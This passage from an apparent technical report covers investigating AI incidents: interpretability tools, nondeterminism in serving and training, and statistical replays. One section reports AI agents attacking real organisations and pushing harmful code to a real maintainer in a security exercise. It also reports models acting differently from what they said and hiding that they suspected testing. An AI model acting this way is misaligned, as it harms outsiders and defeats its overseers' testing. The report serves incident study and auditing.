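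The Jacobian lens translates the activations at a middle layer into words from the model's vocabulary. It uses an average, over many text positions, of how small changes in those activations affect later computation, but some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor readings, then filters out spurious words. They found that it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they present the work as preliminary.

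Another tool, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describes activations in whole sentences. It uses two copies of a model, trained together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

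The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, but it does not explicitly reward true ones, so a fluent description may contain details that the activation does not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and an inquiry would have to do the same. If a tool returned "dangerous request" for the customer's question in the invented case, investigators should also run the tool on harmless questions about the same product. If the phrase appeared for those too, it would be little evidence that the model had represented the customer's question as dangerous.

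Lindsey considers tools that translate activations into text promising, but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. That suggests using them to find leads in an investigation, then confirming those leads with other evidence.

### When the transcript is not what the model processed

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator may keep only the answer. The reasoning can be most of the output. In one of Verma's tests, a model with a limit of 256 tokens spent on average the whole allowance on reasoning and never reached a separate answer. Without the reasoning $r$, the probability of the answer is a sum over everything the model might have written first:

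$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

Nobody can add up all the lines of reasoning the model might have written. Investigators can have the model write a thousand of them and average the results, but they may miss a rare one that led to the dangerous answer. They also can't recover the activations from the original reasoning.

A missing system prompt affects every activation after it. If several drafts of the prompt survive, investigators can compare them using the same likelihood calculation they used for model versions, this time measuring how likely the model is to produce the saved answer after each draft. As before, this assumes that the right candidate is among them.

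Compressed weights are harder to notice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether text alone could distinguish a 4-bit copy of a small model from the 16-bit original. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, 42 per cent of queries revealed the compressed copy. With a narrower prompt, only 6 per cent did, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. An auditor of a live service can choose prompts that make compression easier to detect, but an inquiry has only the question the customer asked.

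Chat software may also drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long, while the log still shows all of them. Suppose the customer in the invented case mentioned early on that a child would be using the product, and the software dropped that message before the model gave the dangerous answer. Teacher forcing on the full log would produce activations that reflect the mention of the child, so investigators might wrongly conclude that the model had the information and disregarded it. Comparing the answer's probability with and without the early message could expose the mistake, but only if the message would have changed the wording. A logged count of the tokens that reached the model would be better evidence.

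## Running the model again to see what it would have said

Teacher forcing requires a transcript of a conversation that took place. If the transcript is missing, or if investigators want to know how the assistant would have replied with a warning in its system prompt, they have to let the model write new text. Even with the right weights and prompt, it may not write the same text twice.

Running the same prompt again can produce different text because most assistants choose their tokens at random. But the text can also vary under greedy selection, which always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times with greedy selection and got 80 different texts.

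### How other customers' requests change an answer

A service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, because graphics processors work far more efficiently that way. The batch changes constantly as requests arrive and finish, so a question may share the processor with three others at one moment and with sixty a minute later.

The size of the batch can determine how the software divides up its sums. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, print part of a kernel, which is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor. This kernel adds up contributions from the earlier text of a conversation, which the server keeps in blocks called pages. It splits the pages into groups, adds up each group in parallel and then combines the totals. When conversations average at least 32 pages, the number of groups is

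$$\min\left(64,\ \left\lceil\frac{528}{8\times\text{batch size}}\right\rceil\right)$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take a conversation of 64 pages. If the server processes it alone, the kernel makes 64 groups of one page each. In a batch of eight such conversations it makes nine groups of about seven pages each. The numbers to be added are the same, but the reduction order is different, so rounding gives a slightly different total.

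That small difference can reverse the ranking of two almost tied tokens, as with the eggs and the butter, and the model then continues the answer from the changed token.

This is more likely to happen in a longer answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a change of batch flips one token in 1,000. The chance of at least one flip is $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18 per cent, in a 200-token answer, and about 86 per cent in 2,000 tokens of written reasoning.

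If the server processed exactly the same batch again, it would normally get the same numbers, but the load on the server varies unpredictably. This affects services on other kinds of chip too. Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which the processor's parallel lanes finish. Thinking Machines point out that the forward pass of a language model usually contains no additions whose order depends on which lane finishes first.

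Changing the software can have the same effect as changing the batch. When Verma switched attention libraries, the change affected 39 to 55 per cent of prompts, so if an inquiry runs the March weights with December's software, many answers will probably be worded differently.

### Software that repeats its answers

Engineers can write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Using such kernels, Thinking Machines got the same text in all 1,000 runs. The kernels are slower because the software can no longer divide the work in the way that suits each batch best.

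Every operation that the model uses needs this property, and a new kernel can easily lack it. Bao and colleagues examined published kernels written by AI agents and found that, of the 83 for which batch invariance was relevant, 19 gave results that depended on the batch. Developers usually test such kernels for speed and approximate correctness, and a kernel can pass both tests even if the last digits of its results change with the batch. When Bao and colleagues added checks for batch invariance to the agents' work, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the kernels kept most of their speed advantage.

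Servers may also read a long prompt in several chunks or all at once, reuse cached work or recompute it, and compute the scores at a given position while generating text or while reading existing text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these variations on two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. It compared the complete list of next-token scores from each pair of runs, bit for bit, on a single type of chip. The table gives the number of exact matches. The vLLM and SGLang rows all use the same attention library.

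| Serving software | Model | Batch changed | Prompt chunked differently | Generating against reading | Cache against fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | Llama, 8 billion | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Llama, 8 billion | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Gemma, 4 billion | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
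| SGLang, deterministic mode | Gemma, 4 billion | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | Both | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

vLLM's batch-invariant mode worked perfectly for one model and failed every test for the other. The attention library mattered as well. On the Llama model, SGLang's deterministic mode matched all 384 positions in the "generating against reading" test with one library and only 3 with another. A log entry that says "deterministic mode on" therefore doesn't establish that an answer can be repeated. Investigators also need to know the model and the library, and should test that combination themselves. A mismatch in this table is only a difference in some digit of the scores, though, and most such differences would leave the chosen token unchanged.

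The "generating against reading" column is also relevant to teacher forcing, in which the model reads an answer it originally generated. In ordinary mode, vLLM's scores for generating and reading matched exactly at only 53 of 384 positions, so investigators who recompute activations from a transcript should expect small discrepancies even on the right machine.

Vosti is a serving program built to pass all of these tests. Its developers define the whole system as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt, random state, model and configuration produce scores that agree to the last bit at every position both answers reach, whatever else the server is doing. To achieve this, Vosti fixes its choice of kernels at startup and reuses a cached page only after checking that exactly the same tokens produced it.

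A computer-checked proof then covers the program in two parts. The first shows that, if the kernels behave as specified, the scores at each step depend only on the request's own tokens. The second shows that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order across batches, prompt lengths and cache layouts. The proof assumes that some components work correctly, including the compiler that translates the kernels for the chip. It does not cover whether the answers are correct, or whether a different chip would give the same ones.

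In tests on seven models, Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons. While generating, it produced 1.36 to 3.19 times as many tokens per second as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

LLM-42, another system from 2026, keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. The server generates several tokens in the ordinary way, then recomputes them with a fixed order of additions. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one, and continues from there. The final text is repeatable as long as the checking pass always adds in the same order. Checking tokens and regenerating rejected ones takes extra computation, but an operator can limit this to the requests that need repeatable answers.

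| Remedy | How it works | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Fix the order of additions whatever the batch | The same scores when only the batch changes, if every kernel complies | Slower arithmetic on every request |
| LLM-42 | Generates quickly, rechecks in a fixed order, rolls back at a disagreement | The same text for the requests it checks | Checking, plus rewriting after a disagreement |
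| Vosti | Fixes the kernels and proves that scheduling and caching cannot change the scores | The same scores under any batching, chunking or caching, in one configuration | Slower than ordinary serving, and limited to kernels the proof covers |

All of these have to be running when the customer asks the question. Suppose the operator used ordinary software on 3 March and the investigators install Vosti in December. They may get the same answer in all 1,000 runs, but the customer may have got a different one in March. If "eggs" and "butter" were almost tied, Vosti would produce the same one every time, while the March server might have produced either, depending on how busy it was.

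### A range of answers and how often each occurs

An assistant that samples its tokens at random can give different answers to the same prompt, some more likely than others. Unless the operator logged the random state, investigators can at most work out how often the assistant would have given each kind of answer.

They restore the system as closely as the records allow and write down what counts as a dangerous instruction before they see any results. Then they sample many answers to the same prompt, using new random numbers each time, and sort and count the answers.

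Rounding affects the overall rate much less than it affects an exact replay. If a different batch moves a token's probability from 0.500 to 0.499, the share of sampled answers containing that token hardly changes, but under greedy selection the same shift can replace the token every time. Random sampling makes the exact text harder to recover but the overall rate less sensitive to unrecorded details of the server.

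Suppose the investigators in the invented case ask the customer's question 300 times and never get the dangerous instruction. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time is

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The rate is therefore below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. By the same rule, investigators need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an answer that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

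This calculation assumes that the person or program sorting the answers recognises every dangerous one. If they miss one in five, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.25 per cent. False alarms matter more when the rate is low. A program that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers will make about ten such mistakes in 1,000 answers, so if it flags 20, perhaps half are mistakes. Someone can read those 20 to find the mistakes, but is less likely to read the other 980, which would include any dangerous answers the program missed.

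More runs also don't correct errors in the reconstruction. If the assistant consulted a web page in March and the page has since changed, 30,000 runs will give a very precise estimate of what the assistant would say after reading the new version.

### What the rate says about 3 March

Suppose the transcript is lost and the operator denies that the assistant ever gave the instruction. Getting no dangerous answers in 300 runs may not be good evidence for the operator. So few runs would probably miss a rate of 0.1 per cent, but if 5,000 customers asked much the same question that month, that rate would have produced about five dangerous answers. The inquiry also chose this conversation because someone reported that it went wrong, not at random.

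The same result would be stronger evidence against a different allegation. If the customer said that the assistant had given the instruction in each of three separate conversations, a rate below 1 per cent would put the chance of that below one in a million. Either the account is wrong, or the system that answered in March differed from the one that the investigators restored, and they can't tell which from sampling alone. If the text of the answer survives, investigators can instead use teacher forcing to calculate its probability directly, even if it is far too rare to turn up in a sample.

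Measuring the effect of a prompt change requires two samples of runs, one for each version of the prompt. Suppose the dangerous instruction appears in 60 of 1,000 runs with the original system prompt and in 20 of 1,000 with the warning added. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 5.7, so the warning clearly makes the instruction less likely to appear.

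The two rates only partly settle whether the warning would have prevented this particular answer. Out of 100 conversations like the customer's, about six go wrong without the warning and two with it. If those two are among the original six, the warning prevents the other four, and if they are different conversations, it prevents all six. So the chance that the warning would have prevented the answer on 3 March is between two-thirds and certainty, before allowing for sampling error. More runs would make the two rates more precise, but they could not narrow this range.

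If the operator logged the random state, investigators can run the altered prompt with the original random numbers and get a single answer. This assumes that the altered prompt would have received the same numbers at the time. Some servers may draw random numbers for all their customers from one shared stream, in which case a longer prompt might have changed which numbers this customer's request received.

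### Agents, tools and other people

At each step, an agent runs a command, opens a web page or sends a message, then reads the result and decides what to do next. Its fortieth step therefore depends on the results of the previous 39, some of which may have come from a website or another person.

Investigators can rerun the model and, whenever it takes the same action as in the original run, give it the recorded result from the log. This takes few resources, and nothing reaches the outside world. But the log only has results for actions taken in the original run, so if the model opens a page that it didn't open then, investigators have no result to give it. Even a model that repeats each recorded action 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without departing from the log in only 37 per cent of reruns.

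Recorded results therefore work best for examining a single decision. Investigators can give the model the true history up to step 39 and have it choose step 40 a few hundred times. Anthropic did something similar in its September study of other incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it correctly recognised as real, apparently because it assumed the target was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. They could not have learned this from the original log, which contained no such clues.

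To follow the agent further, investigators have to rebuild its environment, with copies of the machines, files and web pages as they were at the time. The model can then take a different route and still get a sensible result. Rebuilding the environment takes far more work, and some of it is impossible. For example, nobody knows how a person would have replied to a message the agent never sent. If the original run harmed someone, rerunning it on the live internet could do more harm.

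When investigators rerun an agent, they may use a second language model to simulate the results of its actions. This keeps the experiment contained, but any rate of behavior they measure depends partly on the simulated results. The agent may also detect that its environment is artificial and behave differently.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

All of these difficulties arose after the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in July 2026 that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122, across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Claude Mythos 5, out of that model's 43 runs, a rate of 21 per cent with a margin from roughly 11 to 35 per cent. That rate applies to the conditions of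 the exercise, where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) followed in October. It focuses on the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 tried to get a software maintainer outside the exercise to accept harmful code. The institute wanted to know whether the model did this because it thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, as it had written in its reasoning.

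A long agent run eventually produces more text than the model can take in, so the software replaces the history with a summary and the agent carries on from there. For the replays, according to the full report by Järviniemi and colleagues, the investigators had the software produce such a summary just before the model submitted the harmful code. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real.

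They ran each model 225 times, 25 at each of nine levels, with up to 50 turns per run. A simulator with no internet access used information in the original transcripts to supply the results of the model's actions. Another model sorted the outcomes.

Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. Applied in reverse, the calculation used above for 300 harmless answers puts the true rate under these conditions above about 89 per cent. When the investigators also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12 per cent, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The instruction had a large effect, but it did not stop the model every time.

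The 25 out of 25 isn't comparable to the nine out of 43 in the original exercise, because the replays started from a run that had already gone wrong, just before its most serious step. They show what the model tends to do from that point, but not how often it gets there.

Järviniemi and colleagues also paused the model and asked it about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. When they let it continue the task from the same summary, it attacked anyway. Most of the other models they compared showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, but its size depended on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on. Only asking a model what it would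 have done may therefore produce an answer that doesn't match what it does.

To see whether the July incident was a one-off, the institute also built 100 broadly similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
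| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 did it in none of 300 runs, made up of three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the runs are independent, the earlier formula puts its rate below about 1 per cent. If the model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, there are effectively only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent.

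Some of the other figures are also uncertain. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have gone further with more room. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure may not reflect how it would act on a real network.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the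 models they tested, but disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains why its successors behaved better.

Anthropic had already rebuilt a different incident for its September study. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of those runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent, compared with 1 per cent or less in the institute's scenarios. The two studies used different tasks and counted different actions, so they don't contradict each other. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30 per cent implies for a real network.

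## Re-running training to recover a state that was not saved

All these reruns start from saved weights, but investigating the training data may require weights that nobody saved. Suppose the developer in the invented case discovers that some documents containing bad safety advice went into training at step 41,250. The investigators want to test the model as it was shortly afterwards, at step 41,300. The nearest saved states are from steps 41,000 and 42,000, so they have to repeat 300 steps of training, starting from step 41,000.

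Repeating a training run exactly is harder than repeating an answer, because a rounding difference during training can change the weights and affect every later step, even if it changes no token.

### How identical runs drift apart

Even the same machine may not repeat a training step exactly, because the backward pass, unlike the forward pass, often adds numbers in an order that depends on timing. Many small processors inside a graphics processor (GPU) each compute part of the same gradient, and in the fastest software each adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, ran the backward pass of attention ten times on identical inputs. In the kind of attention that language models use, the largest deviation from a reference pass averaged about 0.0005. When the software fixed the order of the additions, the deviation was zero.

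Changing the chip can have a much larger effect. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model once on an AMD chip and once on an NVIDIA chip, from the same starting state and with the same data in the same order. With the manufacturers' own 4-bit matrix software, the losses differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps, the median gap was 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on computer code, and the largest gaps were 13 and 20 per cent. Training with 4-bit numbers is unusually sensitive to such changes. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predicted tokens with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

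Such gaps matter because the two runs can end up as different models. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small changes during an early, chaotic phase of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. One of its tests blends the weights of the two finished networks in gradually changing proportions. If the loss rises partway between them, the runs have settled on different solutions. Two networks can also be identical except for the numbering of their internal units, so the paper repeats the test after matching the units up. It also found that a small change has rapidly less effect the later in training it is made, so a rerun from a late saved state should stay much closer to the original than one from the beginning.

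*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared which prompts models with 1 billion parameters refused. Refusals correlated at 0.844 between models from repeated runs with the same seed, compared with 0.985 for copies of a single run and 0.814 for runs with different seeds. If the invented developer had lost all its saved states and repeated the whole run from the original seed, it would probably get a model of similar general ability. But on a particular question, such as the one the customer asked, that model could be nearly as poor a guide to the March model as one trained from a different seed.

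### What has to match

Investigators can repeat a training step bit for bit only if they remove every source of difference between the runs. Donaghy and colleagues did this for OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

The first step was to fix the reduction order inside each chip, which is the order in which it adds the terms of a long sum. Such sums occur in every matrix multiplication, in the loss and in the gradients. OPEN-1B's software uses the same order on every type of chip, even where another order would be faster.

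When chips multiply two numbers and add a third, some round once, using an instruction called a fused multiply-add, and others round twice. With three significant digits, the two methods give different results for $1.23\times4.56-5.60$:

$$\text{rounding once: } 5.6088-5.60=0.0088\qquad\text{rounding twice: } 5.61-5.60=0.01$$

The compiler may use the fused instruction for some chips and not for others. Donaghy and colleagues turned that instruction off everywhere.

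Numbers extremely close to zero, called subnormals, need special treatment because chips store them with fewer significant digits and compute with them slowly. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. OPEN-1B's software replaces them with zero on all hardware because it can only use behavior that the least capable chip supports.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. The same seed can produce different numbers on different chips, and even on one NVIDIA GPU the numbers can depend on how the software divides the work among parallel lanes. OPEN-1B uses a generator that computes the number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so the result doesn't depend on which lane computes it or when.

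The order of the data is another problem, because an ordinary data loader produces different batches when the number of GPUs changes. OPEN-1B fixes the order for the whole run in advance. One random generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code. Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Their seeds depend only on the run's constants, including the name of each source. Turning these names into numbers needed care, because Python's built-in method gives a different result each time the program starts.

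The software then cuts the stream of documents into numbered windows before distributing them among the GPUs. With $R$ GPUs, window $m$ goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of $m$ divided by $R$. Window 30 goes to GPU 30 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of eight, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same training step in both. A single machine processes all the windows in order.

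Finally, the GPUs have to combine their gradients. OPEN-1B's cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. Each GPU added up the gradients from its own share of the batch, and the eight GPUs in a machine then added theirs together in numerical order. If $g_1$ to $g_6$ are the results from the six machines, the cluster combined them as

$$\big((g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4)\big)+(g_5+g_6)$$

Anyone who repeats the step has to group the additions in the same way. Standard communication software chooses the grouping to suit the size and wiring of the cluster, so someone re-running the step on a single machine can't tell which grouping to copy. The OPEN-1B team replaced that software too. They also had to replace division, because some chips compute an average by dividing by the number of GPUs while others multiply by its rounded reciprocal, and the results can differ in the last digit unless the number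 of GPUs is a power of two.

### The OPEN-1B run and its audit

Before OPEN-1B, exact replays across types of hardware had involved much smaller models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports using logged rounding decisions to replicate GPT-2 (117 million parameters) exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, which took 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues published the training state every 100 steps, and a hash for every step that covers the batch of data, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's values. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. After each interruption, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, repeated some steps and checked their hashes against those from the first attempt. An inquiry would have to do much the same to recover a state that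 was not saved.

An outsider can repeat a step on an ordinary CPU, a consumer NVIDIA card or an Apple computer. The audit software rebuilds the batch from the seed and the data files. It then computes the gradients of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds them in the same grouping as in the original run, and applies the optimizer. If the hash of the result matches the published one, the step is correct to the last bit. A small computer can't hold 48 sets of gradients in memory, so the software adds each set to a running sum and writes unfinished sums to disk.

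Re-running training is slow. At the speed the team measured per GPU, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run, and a home computer would need longer. The published states are 100 steps apart, so someone checking step 41,350 would first have to repeat the 49 steps after the state saved at 41,300.

Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each certify a few steps. Each certified step links one published hash to the next, so the volunteers can verify the whole run only if they certify every step. The report on OPEN-1B doesn't give the number of steps that outsiders have certified so far. Rhyner and colleagues note that the report claims the run can be repeated on any number of GPUs, but doesn't describe a replay on a different number than the original run used.

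On one machine with eight GPUs, standard PyTorch processed 288,000 tokens per second and OPEN-1B's software processed 42,100, which is 6.8 times slower. On six machines the gap narrowed to 5.2 times, because PyTorch lost more of its speed to communication. These figures exclude the hashes, which took about six seconds per step. With them, OPEN-1B was about 6.7 times slower on six machines. The team computed the hashes outside the GPUs and expects to remove nearly all of the delay by computing them on the GPUs instead.

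With 16-bit numbers, the exact software was 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine, so the team did most of the matrix arithmetic with 8-bit integers. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch model with the same design and data, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 18 per cent lower. The lower precision probably explains most of this gap, since there is no obvious reason why adding numbers in a fixed order would make a model worse.

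OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on ten benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo 2 1B had trained on ten times as much text, so the gap is weak evidence of how much exactness lowers performance.

### Cheaper methods and what they cover

The slowdown is much smaller if a rerun only has to match on the same machines. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of 2 per cent for Megatron Core, a training library that repeats its results only if the arrangement of GPUs stays the same. EasyScale allows the number of GPUs to change with a slowdown of less than 1 per cent. When it also had to match results across types of GPU, the reported slowdown was 236 per cent on image models.

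Attention has been one of the parts of training that slow down more when made deterministic. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library, has a deterministic mode in which the small processors inside a GPU add to each total in a fixed order, each waiting for the one before it. This can reduce the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9 per cent. DASH, a method from Qiang and colleagues, keeps the fixed order but changes the schedule. In one version, each processor starts on a different part of the text, so that no two need to add to the same total at the same moment. DASH made the backward pass up to 1.28 times faster than the old deterministic mode and cut the time for a complete layer by about 5 per cent. It assumes that the batches are the same each time.

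*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) removes the need to add gradient contributions in a fixed order. Before adding them, the software chooses a step size small enough for the gradients and rounds each contribution to a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.01, contributions of 0.123, 0.456 and −0.300 become 12, 46 and −30 steps, which add up to 28 steps, or 0.28, in any order. The exact sum is 0.279, so the method introduces a small error, but the error is the same every time. OPEN-1B's software uses a similar method for one of the gradients in attention.

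On eight typical model shapes, FoldAttention's backward pass was 5 per cent faster than the fastest non-deterministic alternative. Three 2,000-step training runs ended with bit-identical weights. In the speed tests, DASH did slightly worse than the FlashAttention-3 mode it was designed to improve, although it did better on another set of shapes. Achanta used a different type of NVIDIA GPU from Qiang and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement.

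The Chinese company DeepSeek built deterministic kernels for its V4 models. Processors that would otherwise add to the same total each write to their own storage area, and the software then adds up the areas in a fixed order. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model whose sub-networks receive tokens from many GPUs at once, so the software also fixes the order in which those tokens are stored. The kernels are also batch-invariant. DeepSeek uses them in pre-training, later training and serving, and describes the slowdown as minimal. It does not claim that the results would match on another maker's chips.

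A fixed order isn't enough for that with low-precision numbers, because chips from different manufacturers round the intermediate results of a matrix multiplication differently. CertiSum, a system by Rhyner and colleagues, solves this by avoiding rounding. Someone who can keep only three digits can still add 120, 340 and 500 exactly, in any order, because no partial total exceeds 999. CertiSum applies the same idea to MXFP4, a format that gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale and stores each number in 4 bits, which allows only 15 different values.

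Chips add up the products of these numbers in a format with 24 significant binary digits. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers to be multiplied, written as whole multiples of a common unit, no partial total needs rounding as long as

$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

On web text, 99.2 per cent of results met this condition. Checking it directly would take as much work as the multiplication, so CertiSum first runs a quicker test. It multiplies the sum of the absolute values in one row by the largest absolute value in the other. If the product is below $2^{24}$, the true total must be too. When this and some stricter tests fail, CertiSum recomputes the result with a slower, exact method. For attention and nearly all of the weight gradients, it uses exact methods from the start.

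Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and on NVIDIA chips, and the complete training states matched bit for bit. They ran this test on one GPU and on four, but no sum was split between GPUs. A second test, on AMD chips only, did split sums between GPUs and changed the arrangement of GPUs four times during the run. The weights still matched those from a single GPU.

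With larger inputs, CertiSum took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than an inexact version of itself, and it was usually faster than ordinary 16-bit training. It was 16 to 22 per cent slower on computer code, mainly because code required more checking and exact recomputation.

| System | Repeat on the same setup | Different batching | Different number of GPUs | Another maker's chips | What it covers | Reported cost |
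|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | Yes | No | Not addressed | Not addressed | Backward pass of attention | Up to 1.28 times faster than the earlier deterministic mode |
| FoldAttention | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed | Backward pass of attention | About none |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Yes | Yes | Not claimed | Not claimed | Training and serving | Minimal, with no figure |
| CertiSum | Yes | Yes | Yes, tested on AMD | Yes, for 200 steps | Training with 4-bit numbers | 11.8 to 60.5 per cent |
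| OPEN-1B | Yes | Not addressed | Designed for it | Yes | A complete pre-training run | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |

### What a rerun would cost in the invented case

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For the whole of the invented run, that comes to

$$6\times8\times10^{9}\times4\times10^{11}\approx1.9\times10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

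A modern GPU can perform about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second in training, roughly what PyTorch achieved on one machine in the OPEN-1B tests. The table gives the computing time in GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). The last column assumes that exactness makes training six times slower.

| Stretch of training | GPU-hours at ordinary speed | GPU-hours if six times slower |
|---|---|---|
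| Step 41,000 to step 41,300 | 40 | 240 |
| Step 41,000 to step 42,000 | 133 | 800 |
| The whole run | 13,300 | 80,000 |

Investigators need to re-run the full 1,000 steps to compare their result with the next saved state. With 64 GPUs, this would take about two hours, or half a day at the slower speed.

That is a manageable amount of computing, but the developer would have had to prepare for it. As with Vosti, installing exact software in December would not help if the original run had used ordinary software. To make the 800-hour rerun possible on any hardware, the developer would have had to use 80,000 GPU-hours for the original training instead of 13,300.

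A deterministic mode that used 2 per cent more GPU time would have added only about 270 GPU-hours to the original run. But investigators would still need the same type of GPU in the same arrangement, with the same software, and the developer might have replaced its machines by December. The developer also could not avoid the problem by saving every state, because 100,000 states at 112 GB each would take up about 11,000 TB.

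If the original run was not deterministic, investigators can still approximate the model at step 41,300 by retraining from the state saved at step 41,000. The early chaotic phase will probably be over by then, so small rounding differences over 300 steps may not change the model's behaviour much. To check, they could repeat those 300 steps several times and see whether all the resulting versions give the dangerous instruction about equally often.

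They could also compare the weights of these reruns at step 42,000 with the saved ones. If the reruns differ from the saved state much more than they differ from one another, something besides timing has probably changed. The investigators may have used the wrong data order or a different type of chip, for example, or missed an intervention by the developer. OPEN-1B's software automatically skipped ten steps because two batches produced unusually large gradients. A rerun would apply the same rule, but it can't repeat something that an engineer did by hand and didn't write down.

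Investigators should first test the two saved states, which requires no training. If the model gives the dangerous instruction equally often at steps 41,000 and 42,000, the documents at step 41,250 probably had little lasting effect on that behavior, and the state at step 41,300 may not be worth recovering.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

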